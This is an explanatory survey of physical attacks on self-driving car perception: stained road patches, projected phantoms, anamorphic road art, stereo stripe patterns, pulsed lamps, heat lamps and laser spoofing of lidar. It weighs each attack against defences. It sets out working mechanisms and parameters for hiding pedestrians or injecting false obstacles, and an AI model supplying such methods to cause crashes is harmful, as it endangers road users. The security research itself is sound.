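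The researchers then drove a real Toyota Camry at 28 mph and fed its software false lane readings recorded in the simulation. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Its lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same false readings. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency braking never activated. The team did not drive a car over a full-size printed patch, so the complete attack remains untested on a road.

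### Which safety systems help

The Camry had emergency braking, but the test did not show how much such systems help across different situations, or how much an alert driver adds. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, examined both in simulation with a newer version of OpenPilot. They injected errors based on those reported in earlier patch studies instead of showing the software any patches, so their results apply only to patches that have already fooled the network.

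One type of error bent the car's intended path, as a patch on the road might. Another made the vehicle ahead seem farther away, as a patch on its rear might, and a third combined the two. With no safety measures, the car collided or left its lane in all 120 runs of each type. The table shows the share of these accidents that each measure prevented when the driver took 2.5 seconds to react.

| Safety measure | Path error | Distance error | Both errors |
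|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 48% | 40% | 69% |
| Emergency braking using the deceived camera | 40% | 19% | 26% |
| Emergency braking using a separate sensor | 41% | 100% | 42% |
| Driver and limits on commands | 46% | 45% | 38% |
| Driver, limits and braking with a separate sensor | 53% | 100% | 52% |
| Machine-learning backup controller | 40% | 33% | 23% |

Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident caused by a distance error. No combination prevented much more than half of the accidents caused by path errors, and the smaller differences in the path-error column could be due to chance. The 41% for emergency braking may be too high for an attack like the dirty patch. The simulated car always had another vehicle ahead, and it braked because it was accelerating towards that vehicle. Sato and colleagues designed the dirty patch for an open road, where nothing would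 trigger the brakes.

Drivers who reacted in one second prevented 78% of accidents caused by path errors, compared with 40% for those who took 3.5 seconds. Drivers who took 2.5 seconds still prevented some of these accidents, even though the dirty patch took the car to the lane line in 0.9 seconds, probably because the injected error caused a slower drift. On a very slippery road, the driver, command limits and emergency braking together prevented only 18% of these accidents, compared with 47% on a dry road.

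Adding protections sometimes led to more accidents. When both errors occurred, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver, limits on acceleration and braking commands, and emergency braking together prevented only about half. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to emergency braking, which overrode the driver's steering. Their figures suggest another cause as well, because the driver and the limits without emergency braking prevented only 38%. A carmaker therefore cannot add up results for separate safety systems to estimate the protection of the whole car.

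### Another vehicle that chooses the route

Emergency braking responds to an imminent collision, so it doesn't protect against an attack that makes the car drive smoothly to the wrong place. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) designed such an attack in *Beyond Crash*. The attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the attacking vehicle. The screen switches between patterns that make the victim's car steer left, steer right or go straight. A rear-facing camera tracks the car's response, and the attacker's software chooses the next pattern to correct any error.

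This gives the attacker a feedback loop like the one in lane centring, so no single pattern has to work perfectly. The researchers tested two research driving models in simulation, each on 39 false routes with one to three junctions. The victim's steering changed in the intended direction after only about three-quarters of the switches, but both models still reached the attacker's destination on 34 of the routes. Across the two models, the success rate fell from 25 of 26 on routes with one junction to 20 of 26 on those with three.

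The hijacked car mostly drove normally. It ran no red lights, but it didn't stop for a full second at two of five stop signs. Heavy rain and reflections from a low sun weakened the attack. On 14 one-junction routes, a filter that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced complete hijacks from 13 to 9. In the four additional cases where the attack fell short, the car still covered at least 98% of the false route.

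Both driving models steered mainly from a front camera, and in the main tests the attacker had access to the model or a similar one. A commercial robotaxi usually also has lidar and a detailed map, and it should detect the first missed turn by comparing its position with the planned route. If it then simply calculates a new route, the attacker can continue at the next junction. A vehicle that stops or calls for help after repeated unexplained departures from its route would be harder to lead away.

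### What small cars can show

Sun and colleagues also tested their patterns indoors on a small robot car, with a phone as the lead vehicle's screen. The robot had instructions to go straight, but it steered an average of 20.5° left with one pattern and 13.1° right with another. This shows that the patterns can control steering through a real camera, but the robot did not follow a false route through a series of junctions.

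In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), Nguyen, Lee and Husain projected false lane lines in front of another small vehicle and ran ten trials of each type of attack. The lines shifted the vehicle's steering output by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.72 when the researchers altered the steering commands directly. The false lines did not slow the computer down, so a monitor that looks for signs of overload would not detect them.

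Success on a small vehicle is good evidence that a pattern can still work after it is printed and filmed, but weak evidence that it would steer a full-size car out of its lane. A printed road at one-twelfth scale can fill the same part of a camera's image as a real one, and the printer, camera and lighting are all real. But the vehicle used by Nguyen and colleagues travelled at only 1 to 2 metres per second, with one camera, a simple controller and no other sensors to check the false lines against. A car at 45 mph travels at 20 metres per second, and its weight, tyres and steering limits determine how far it drifts before the software or driver can correct it.

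### Ordinary marks and malicious ones

Tar seams, repairs, worn paint and old lines left over from construction work can mislead lane detection without anyone intending it, and they are normal in the operational design domain (ODD) of almost any car. *LanEvil* (2024), a benchmark of lane detection in misleading scenes, found that training on difficult examples improved robustness to lighting effects by only 3.76%.

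The dirty patch is designed to look like these ordinary marks. Even the most visible version was less prominent than some real stains that Sato and colleagues photographed. In a survey of 100 drivers, fewer than 15% said they would take control 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane when shown either of the two fainter versions, about the same share as for a clean repair patch. The researchers also found that none of the popular lane-centring systems they checked listed dirty patches among the conditions it could not handle, so the attack falls within the systems' stated operational design domains (ODDs).

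As with altered signs, excluding suspicious marks from the ODD works only if the car can detect them. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious patches and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, and one patch in a million is malicious. Only about one alarm in 10,000 would be genuine. A car that passed 100 patches on a journey would ask the driver to take over about once per trip, almost always because of a false alarm, and drivers would soon learn to ignore the requests.

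Filtering the camera image does not solve the problem either. Sato and colleagues tried five common filters, and at every setting that left normal driving unaffected, the attack still worked at least 99% of the time. A filter strong enough to remove the stains would probably also remove worn lane lines.

Checking where the planned path leads is more promising than judging what the mark looks like. If the path heads for the road edge or crosses a lane boundary on the map, the car should not rely on it, whether the cause is an attack or a tar seam. Lidar can help, since paint and asphalt reflect laser light differently. However, a map check fails if the car's estimate of its position is wrong, and at roadworks it is as unreliable for lane lines as it is for temporary signs. Crews there often leave the old lines partly visible beside the new ones.

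After a crash, the car's records may show that it veered at a stained patch of road, but not whether someone designed the stains. An investigator could rearrange the same stains in simulation and test whether most arrangements also make the car veer. If only the original does, an attack is more plausible but not proven. Cars pass so many stained patches that a few natural ones may have the same effect by chance, and those are the ones most likely to cause crashes. A maker that attributes every such crash to wear and tear could miss an attack and so overestimate how often ordinary marks cause crashes.

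## Projected images and other phantom obstacles

An attacker who uses light can switch it off once the car has reacted, whereas paint and stickers stay on the road. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial driver assistance systems with projected and displayed pictures of people and road signs, and both reacted as if the objects were real. They call such a picture a phantom, an image without depth that a car treats as a solid object.

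A camera does not measure distance, so a person 20 metres away and a half-size picture of that person 10 metres away produce the same image. A detector has to rely on appearance, learning which outlines, colours and textures go with the label "pedestrian". If its training images include no projections labelled as fake, the training does not teach it to tell a projected person from a real one. The team found that a widely used detector also labelled people in advertisements as pedestrians.

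Other evidence could expose a phantom. As a car moves, the near parts of a solid object shift across the image faster than the far parts, while a flat picture shifts as a single plane. Real pedestrians also don't vanish after half a second. But a detector that processes one frame at a time uses neither clue, and a tracker like Apollo's, which requires four consecutive detections, accepts an object after 0.2 seconds at twenty frames a second.

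### A projected pedestrian and a doctored advertisement

The researchers tested the Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware, and the Mobileye 630, an add-on device that warns the driver but doesn't control the car. In one test they projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph. The car displayed a person on its dashboard and braked to 14 mph. When the team projected a road sign, the Mobileye device showed the driver the wrong speed limit, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. These projections worked at night, when they were visible. The first version of *Phantom of the ADAS*, from January 2020, also describes phantoms that made the Tesla steer towards the oncoming lane.

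In a second variant, the attacker needs control of a digital billboard instead of a projector. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, took a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube and inserted a stop sign into one corner for half a second. They played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road, and the Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped. The Mobileye device also gave false notifications in response to a billboard.

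The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, and the phantom pedestrian should have produced no echo. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and brakes for anything the camera detects, even if no other sensor confirms it. Their inference is plausible because ultrasonic sensors have a short range and radar reflects weakly from people, so a missing echo is poor evidence that nobody is there.

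The tests used whole vehicles on a road, which is rare for attacks in this field. However, the team presented the braking and billboard tests as demonstrations and did not report a success rate over repeated runs. The hardware is also now at least six years old.

### How long a phantom has to last

Accounts of this work give both 125 and 420 milliseconds as the time a phantom must appear to fool a system. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) attributes the shorter figure to the Mobileye 630 and the longer one to the Tesla. The security company Kaspersky gives the same figures but rounds the Tesla's to 400 milliseconds. The confusion probably comes from the headline on the researchers' own project page, which describes the Tesla stopping for a sign shown for 125 milliseconds. Their published description of the Tesla billboard test gives 500 milliseconds.

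The Tesla figure comes from a separate experiment with the car facing a white screen two metres away. The team made 24 videos for a projector running at 24 frames a second. The first video showed a stop sign for one frame at a time, the second for two frames, and so on up to a full second. The sign's start time varied so that it could appear at any point within a second. In this test, the Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames, but shorter exposures may sometimes work too. A moving car farther from the image might need a longer exposure.

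At 60 km/h a car travels about two metres in 125 milliseconds and seven metres in 0.42 seconds. A driver watching the road may not notice a sign that appears so briefly in the corner of an advertisement, and would then have no explanation for the braking. The researchers point out that the attack leaves no physical evidence at the scene. The car's video may still show the sign, since half a second is ten frames at twenty frames a second, but to find it, the maker would have to keep the recording and somebody would have to examine it frame by frame.

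### Four networks that judge whether a sign is real

Nassi and colleagues' countermeasure, GhostBusters, checks each sign after the detector has found it. It uses the camera alone and consists of four small neural networks, each of which receives different information:

- The light network receives only the brightness of the sign, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one.
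- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network receives the sign in full colour, where bricks or leaves may show through a projection.
- The depth network receives the movement of each part of the picture between frames.

A fifth network combines the outputs of the other four into one decision. The researchers trained the system on real signs filmed while driving through a city at night, and on phantoms projected onto nine different surfaces. With the threshold set so that it rejected no real signs, the system caught 99.4% of phantoms, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the same task. Across seven sign detectors, it cut the success rate of phantom attacks from about 90% to below 1% on average. Each check took 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor, fast enough for use in a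 moving car.

The false-alarm rate of zero needs careful interpretation, because a false alarm here means that the car ignores a real stop sign. The researchers chose the threshold to give no false alarms in their data. The test set had 5,108 images, including phantoms. Even if all of them had been independent pictures of real signs, finding no errors would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with rejecting about one real sign in 1,700, and a car can pass that many signs in a few weeks.

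An attacker who knows about the countermeasure can design phantoms to defeat it. The team tried eight white-box methods, and the combined system's accuracy was on average more than 50% better than that of any single network. They argue that the attacker's tasks conflict in practice, since a smooth wall gives a clean image but is an odd place for a road sign. This argument is good against projectors but weaker against a screen mounted where a sign would normally stand, because a real sign is also flat, which leaves little difference for the depth network to detect, and because the training phantoms were all projections. A printed false sign on a post would reflect light just as a real one does. GhostBusters also checks only signs, so it would not cover the phantom pedestrian that made the Tesla brake.

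### Road art that looks solid from one position

Unlike projections, painted images remain clear in daylight. Pavement artists have long drawn stretched pictures that look three-dimensional from one viewpoint, a technique called anamorphosis. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, applied it to driving by placing distorted images of cars on a simulated road. From the height of a car's camera and at the right distance, the image looks like a vehicle standing in the lane.

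The geometry limits what an attacker can draw. To look like an object of height h whose base is d metres from a camera at height H, the picture must extend along the road for a length of

L = dh/(H − h)

For a camera 1.5 metres above the road and 8 metres away, an illusion that appears one metre high must cover 16 metres of road. The required length grows without limit as the illusion's height approaches the camera's, so a flat image on the road cannot show this camera a standing adult.

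Shuvo and Hossain designed the images using one detector and tested them on four others in CARLA, a driving simulator, without painting a real road or driving a real car. The illusion began to fool detectors from about ten metres away. In clear weather, the success rate reached 100% at seven to eight metres against the most vulnerable detector. Rain, dusk and darkness weakened the effect but did not remove it.

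At 30 mph, a car covers eight metres in 0.6 seconds. The paper concludes that this is too little time for a safe manoeuvre, so the car must brake hard and risk a collision from behind. The braking would be brief, though, because the illusion breaks up when the car reaches the drawing. A car that braked at 6 m/s² from the moment of detection would still be doing about 20 mph at that point. If the car also broadcasts hazard warnings, the false alarm can reach other vehicles. In a separate network simulation, such messages delayed genuine safety updates.

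Estimating depth from a single image is an unreliable defence against flat pictures, because the software relies on the same perspective cues as the artist. *Stereo Anywhere*, a 2024 paper on depth estimation, includes photographs of 26 scenes with flat patterns that look like holes in walls or floors, and reports that they easily fooled single-camera methods. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 3,000 scenes of this kind and found that methods using two or more views also failed on some of them. That is more surprising, because two views contain real geometric information about distance.

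### Stripes that move an obstacle

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. The same point appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and the gap between them, the disparity d, gives the distance:

z = fb/d

Here f is the focal length and b is the distance between the lenses. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an early attack on this calculation that used light sources to create false depth. A newer method uses only a repeating pattern. To find the disparity, software takes a small patch of the left image and looks for the best match along the same row of the right image. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, the patch matches almost equally well at d, d + s and d − s, and tiny differences decide which position the software chooses.

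In a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an object 12 metres away has a disparity of seven pixels. If a matching error increases the disparity by three pixels, the calculated distance falls to 8.4 metres. If it decreases the disparity by three pixels, the distance rises to 21 metres. The same size of matching error therefore causes a larger distance error when it makes an obstacle seem farther away.

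Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, traced those tiny differences to how the camera samples pixels and corrects for its lenses, and used them to control the result. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo with lidar were also vulnerable. Repetition alone may not be enough to mislead a camera, since *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a patch with a simple repeated pattern, seven metres from the camera, produced an estimate of 7.1 metres. The two findings are compatible if the attack depends on matching the pattern to the camera's sampling.

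The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear too close to the software. In a driving test, half a second of the pattern triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework, and simulations in CARLA extended the result to 40 km/h. The opposite error could be worse, because a car travelling at 30 mph will brake too late if a stationary van 15 metres ahead seems to be 35 metres away.

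Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, notes that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. The defence treats both cases alike. The software checks whether several positions match almost equally well and suppresses the doubtful stereo distances, so the maker doesn't have to work out whether anyone intended the pattern. The drawback is that the car may have no distance for a real railing until another sensor supplies one.

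### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

Light can also damage an image before any detector receives it. A single exposure cannot record both a bright sky and a dark underpass, so many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). Long exposures capture shadows and short ones capture highlights. In one commercial sensor they last about 0.8, 6 and 50 milliseconds. Merging relies on the lighting staying the same across all the exposures.

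Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke that assumption with a pulsing lamp, whose flashes fall unevenly across the exposures. The attacker needs a line of sight to the camera but no knowledge of its software. Results on eight cameras varied widely. Pulses made a home security camera's picture darker than it was with no lamp, although steady light of the same intensity made it brighter. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames lost at least 80% of their brightness compared with steady light. Other cameras produced a brighter picture. HDR does not fully explain the darkening, because a camera without it also lost at least half its picture brightness in more than a quarter of frames.

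Only one of the eight was a driving camera. The researchers installed it in a parked car running OpenPilot and put the lamp three metres in front. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot normally displayed a red path when an object blocked the way, but it displayed no path while the lamp was pulsing. Because the car was parked, the test does not show whether it would have braked, continued or handed control to the driver.

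In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond ten metres and almost disappeared in daylight. A car at 30 mph covers ten metres in three-quarters of a second, so a roadside lamp would have little time to work, though a lamp on the vehicle ahead would have longer. Domeke and colleagues' defence compares the exposures and discards one that does not fit the others. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and cut the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. Their unoptimised version added 109 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that delivers twenty images a second. They tested it only with one corrupted exposure out of three.

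### Heat sources and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, so darkness and glare affect them less. Companies including Zoox and Nuro have fitted their vehicles with them to help detect pedestrians at night and in fog. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Heat is On*, found that an ordinary heat lamp, whose radiation people cannot see, could disrupt the cameras in three ways.

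One weakness is how the camera converts temperature into shades of grey. When temperatures in a scene vary widely, it can spread the available shades evenly between the coldest and hottest points. Suppose a street ranges from 20 to 40 degrees and a pedestrian's clothing and skin average 34. The pedestrian is then 70% of the way up the scale. If a single object at 220 degrees enters the scene, the pedestrian drops to 7% and nearly merges with the background. The researchers measured drops of up to 91%, wherever the pedestrian stood. At one typical camera setting, between 19% and 61% of the images in three public datasets met the conditions for this without any attack.

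A second weakness is in the camera's calibration, which can leave a phantom in the image after the attack is over. Every few minutes, the camera estimates a correction for each pixel. If a hot, person-shaped object is in view at that moment, the camera keeps subtracting its heat after the vehicle has driven away, which leaves a person-shaped mark in the image until the next calibration. The third weakness is a reflection inside the lens that keeps the shape of the heat source.

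The researchers put three cameras on a car, drove it at 40 km/h, and ran three detectors on the recorded images. The ranges in the table cover the three detectors.

| Thermal camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian detected after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | at least 92% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | at least 84% |

These tests used real sensors on a moving vehicle, but nothing in the car acted on the detections. The conditions also helped the attacker. For at least some of the outdoor tests, the team set the Boson to behave as it would in a scene with widely varying temperatures. The heat source had to be between half a metre and three metres from the camera for up to about a minute to create the false pedestrians, which in traffic would mean a vehicle waiting at a light. The lens reflections worked only within about two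 metres, and the team tested them on a ground robot moving at walking pace.

Adding an ordinary camera gave only limited protection. The researchers tested two models that combine visible and thermal images. Even with the visible images untouched, the heat source reduced one model's pedestrian accuracy score by 0.80, from at least 0.94 out of 1, and the other's by 0.31. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, notes that driving software often gives thermal detections more weight when the visible image has little contrast. In those cases, the attack is strongest in the conditions for which makers add thermal cameras. Excluding very hot areas before choosing the shades of grey solved most of the first problem, reducing the loss in detection accuracy from 50% to 4%.

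### When to brake for something that may not exist

A maker can make phantoms less effective by requiring more evidence before the car brakes, but the same rule delays braking for real people. Let p be the probability that a detected pedestrian is real, M the harm of failing to brake for a real one, and B the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)B, or

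p > B/(B + M)

If hitting a pedestrian is a thousand times worse than braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the probability that a pedestrian is really there exceeds about 0.1%. The policy that Nassi and colleagues suspected in the Tesla therefore makes sense, even when only the camera detects a pedestrian.

The weakness is that a maker estimates p from ordinary driving, where projected pedestrians are extremely rare, and B from average traffic, where an unnecessary stop is usually just a nuisance. An attacker can choose a place where both estimates are wrong, such as a fast road on which lorries follow closely. If a car brakes hard at 30 mph and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second vehicle needs a gap of 20 metres to avoid a collision, which is more than many drivers leave.

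The obvious compromise is to brake only if a detection persists, but the delay can be dangerous. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. If the car takes 0.2 seconds to confirm the detection and then brakes at 6 m/s², it stops just in time. If it waits another half-second to rule out a phantom like the one in the advertisement, it hits the pedestrian at about 20 mph. An attacker can also respond by leaving the image up longer, though people are then more likely to notice it.

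Gentle braking during the extra half-second recovers part of the loss. At 3 m/s², the car would hit the pedestrian at about 13 mph instead of 20. If the detection were false, the car would lose only about 3 mph, and following drivers would have much more room. The best response also depends on how closely other vehicles are following, which a car with rear sensors can measure.

The rule can be stricter for signs than for people. A real stop sign is normally visible for several seconds and grows steadily in the image as the car approaches, so a car loses little by ignoring one that appears suddenly and lasts half a second. Ignoring such brief signs would have defeated the doctored advertisement, but the same approach would not help with a phantom pedestrian projected beside a row of parked vans, because a real pedestrian can appear there just as suddenly.

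## Laser spoofing of lidar

A lidar should detect only flat road where a camera detects a projected pedestrian, but an attacker can still spoof it with a suitable laser. A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own light, and the laser can send it light that it processes as a reflection.

### How a false pulse replaces a real echo

If the echo of a lidar pulse returns after a time t, the object that reflected it is at a distance of

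d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, and the division by two allows for the trip out and back. A round trip of one microsecond, a millionth of a second, means that the object is about 150 metres away. A timing error of a hundredth of a microsecond moves the point by 1.5 metres.

A basic lidar accepts any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives while it is waiting for an echo, and an attacker's pulse can easily be stronger than the real echo. The lidar's own pulse scatters in all directions when it hits an object, while the attacker's beam travels straight to the sensor. If a dull surface 50 metres away reflects 10% of the light, a receiver with a ten-square-centimetre opening collects only about one part in 80 million of the original pulse. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) explains that many lidars by default keep only the strongest return in each direction,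 on the assumption that strong echoes come from nearby objects, which matter most. The false pulse then replaces the true echo, and the measured point moves nearer or farther along the same line.

Appearing attacks on lidar inject points where there is nothing, and hiding attacks remove a real object's points by displacing them. Removal works wherever the points end up, as long as they are off the object, so it does not need the accurate timing that injection needs for every point.

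### From ten false points to a whole car

In 2015, Petit and colleagues injected false points into a lidar's output by capturing its pulses and sending them back. A relayed pulse can only arrive late, so the false points always appeared farther away than the attacker. In 2017, Shin and colleagues overcame this limit with a device that detected one pulse, used the lidar's fixed firing sequence to predict when the next ones would follow, and fired early enough to place points closer to the lidar than the device was. It could produce about ten points in a single row against a stationary sensor.

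Ten false points are too few to make an obstacle. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) increased the number to about 100, of which 60 were stable, and tested whether driving software would detect an object. They added the false points to lidar scans from Californian streets and ran the result through Baidu's Apollo software. They tried the recorded patterns unchanged, then at 100 different angles around the car, then in 100 random shapes. Apollo did not detect a false object in any of these tests. The points covered only 8 degrees of the lidar's view, while a real car just ahead covers about 15 degrees and returns some 2,000 points.

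The team then used full knowledge of Apollo's neural network to search for arrangements of points that the network would mistake for an obstacle. With 60 points, the search succeeded about 75% of the time, and Apollo classified all the false objects as vehicles. So few points were enough partly because Apollo flattened each scan into a grid viewed from above, which lost height information. In one case it merged 20 false points with reflections from the road surface into an obstacle of 283 points.

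In Apollo's simulator, a false vehicle made a car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. That is a deceleration of about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver. The simulator did not model physics and only carried out the planner's decisions, so the test is evidence of the decision to brake, not of how the car would have moved. In a second simulation, a car waiting at a red light did not move after the light turned green, because the false obstacle was closer than the 15 metres of clearance Apollo needed to pass it.

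Better optics soon made the search for special patterns unnecessary. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that injected more than 6,000 points across over 80 degrees, enough to draw a complete car. The points were accurate to about 10 centimetres within a scan, though the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. This result undermined some proposed defences that had assumed false objects would always be sparse or badly formed.

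But the target was the Velodyne VLP-16, a 2016 model that nearly all earlier studies had also used. The team tried injection on seven lidars and could draw a shape of their choice only on the VLP-16. Much of the published evidence on injection therefore applies to one old sensor.

### Making real objects disappear

Lidars and driving software discard points very close to the sensor, because such readings are inaccurate and often come from the car's own roof. The removal attack that Cao and colleagues published in 2023 exploits this filter by placing false points inside the discarded zone. Each false point replaces a real echo, and the filter then deletes the false point.

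The attack removed the points from up to 45 degrees of the lidar's view. To find out how much of an object has to vanish to escape detection, Cao and colleagues deleted points from recordings of 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles, one degree at a time. Erasing the pedestrians took 8 degrees and erasing the vehicles took 24, but Apollo's detector failed at 3 and 15 degrees. Deleting the pedestrians' points also cut the detection rates of three systems that combined lidar with camera images from between 63% and 80% to 4% or less, even though the camera images were untouched.

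The team also drove a car towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h while a tracking device aimed the laser at the lidar on the car's roof. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time. In simulation, a car running Apollo accelerated to 32 km/h and hit a pedestrian or a stopped vehicle, even when the attack hid the obstacle for only 40% of the journey. By the time the obstacle reappeared, the car was too close to stop.

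A defence against injecting fake objects can make real ones easier to hide. CARLO, an earlier countermeasure, rejects objects whose sparse points suggest they are fake. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker had to erase points across an average of 2.7 degrees with CARLO running and 3.3 degrees without it, because CARLO sometimes rejected a partly erased pedestrian as fake.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

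As lidars became common, makers had to stop them from picking up each other's pulses. Some of the features they added also hinder attackers. Sato's team studied nine lidars, six of them from the newer generation, and measured how much protection these features gave.

Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker can't predict when the lidar will fire. A false pulse still produces a point, but not at the distance the attacker intended. The typical error ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres across the lidars that used it. These errors scatter the points of a false car along the lidar's lines of sight.

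How much this helped depended on the detector. The success rate of simulated injection fell from 88% to an average of 10% against the detector in Apollo, but stayed at 100% against a network of the same design trained on the public nuScenes dataset. That network detected vehicles from as few as ten points, so even scattered fake points were enough to fool it. The same sensitivity made it better at detecting real vehicles that had lost most of their points. A maker that chooses training data for accuracy in ordinary traffic may therefore unknowingly influence which kind of attack will work.

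Pulse fingerprinting adds a form of authentication. The Hesai XT32 lidar fires two pulses for each measurement and varies the gap between them. It apparently accepts a return only if the gap matches, though Sato and colleagues inferred this from measurements because the maker does not document it.

Neither feature fully prevented attacks, because an attacker can hide a real object without precise timing. The researchers devised a cruder attack that floods the lidar with pulses, so that at least one false pulse arrives during almost every measurement, even when the lidar randomizes its timing. The object's points then appear at random distances, which obscures its shape. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector missed five real cars for ten seconds.

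But flooding removed only about 2% of the XT32's points. The team applied the measured removal rates in simulated drives where a car running Apollo approached a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h. With each of three other lidars, the car crashed in all ten runs when the attack began at least 18 metres from the vehicle. With the XT32 it never crashed, although simulated attacks at this level had hidden vehicles from some detectors up to 32% of the time. As in the stop-sign simulations, scattered misses like these rarely make the tracking software drop an object.

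### A car at 60 km/h

Until 2025, no published laser attack had targeted a lidar on a vehicle travelling faster than about 5 km/h, and fingerprinting seemed to block attacks that remove objects from the lidar's output. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues addressed both limitations in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*.

Aiming the laser is difficult at long range because an error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres at 100 metres. An ordinary camera could not find the lidar from even ten metres away, but an infrared camera shows it as a bright spot because a lidar constantly emits infrared light. The team's roadside device tracked this spot and turned to keep its laser on the car from 110 metres away. Manufacturers cannot remove this weakness because the sensor has to emit light to work.

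To defeat fingerprinting, the researchers relied on chance matches. Suppose that false pulses arrive at intervals of T and the lidar accepts a gap that is wrong by up to τ. The probability of a match is then roughly

min(1, τ/T)

Faster pulses match more often, but they overheat the laser, which then becomes too weak to overpower the real echo. The team's device fired only while the lidar was scanning the object to be hidden, so the laser could cool for the rest of each rotation. Indoors, with everything stationary and a few metres apart, this removed at least 96% of the points within the target area on two fingerprinting lidars. The earlier flooding attack had removed at most about 20%.

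For the high-speed tests, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road towards a pedestrian. The pedestrian stood two metres outside the lane and ten metres from the attack device. The driver made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and speed made little difference to the results. The table gives the results at 60 km/h for two lidars, and how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack. The Livox Horizon has random timing, and the Hesai AT128 has fingerprinting.

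| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: normal detection | AT128: attack success | AT128: normal detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

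On the Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The evidence is strong, because without the attack the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres. Sato and colleagues give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, without any allowance for reaction time. If a car at that speed first detects the pedestrian at 20 metres, scans ten times a second and, like Apollo's tracker, needs four detections in a row, it travels another five metres before it starts to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h.

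The attack on the AT128 succeeded every time beyond 40 metres but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. Even without an attack, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that closer range, so the laser may have had no effect there. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light and so did not trigger the attack. They expect a better receiver to fix this. In the attack as tested, a car travelling at 60 km/h still had some chance of detecting the pedestrian in time to stop, so fingerprinting gave useful protection.

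The team also injected a false wall in front of a car that was travelling at 60 km/h and carried an older lidar with a predictable scan. The wall had about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away. A false wall may need to last only a few scans to cause hard braking, whereas removal has to keep working as the car approaches.

### A collision with an inflatable car

No driving software controlled the car in the high-speed tests, so they could not show how a vehicle would respond. The researchers then ran a closed-loop test, in which the attack affects how the vehicle moves and has to adjust to that movement. They used a development vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and put an SUV-sized inflatable car in its path. The vehicle stopped seven metres short when there was no attack, but during the attack the software failed to detect the inflatable car and the vehicle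 hit it at about 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a false wall and stayed still while the attack lasted.

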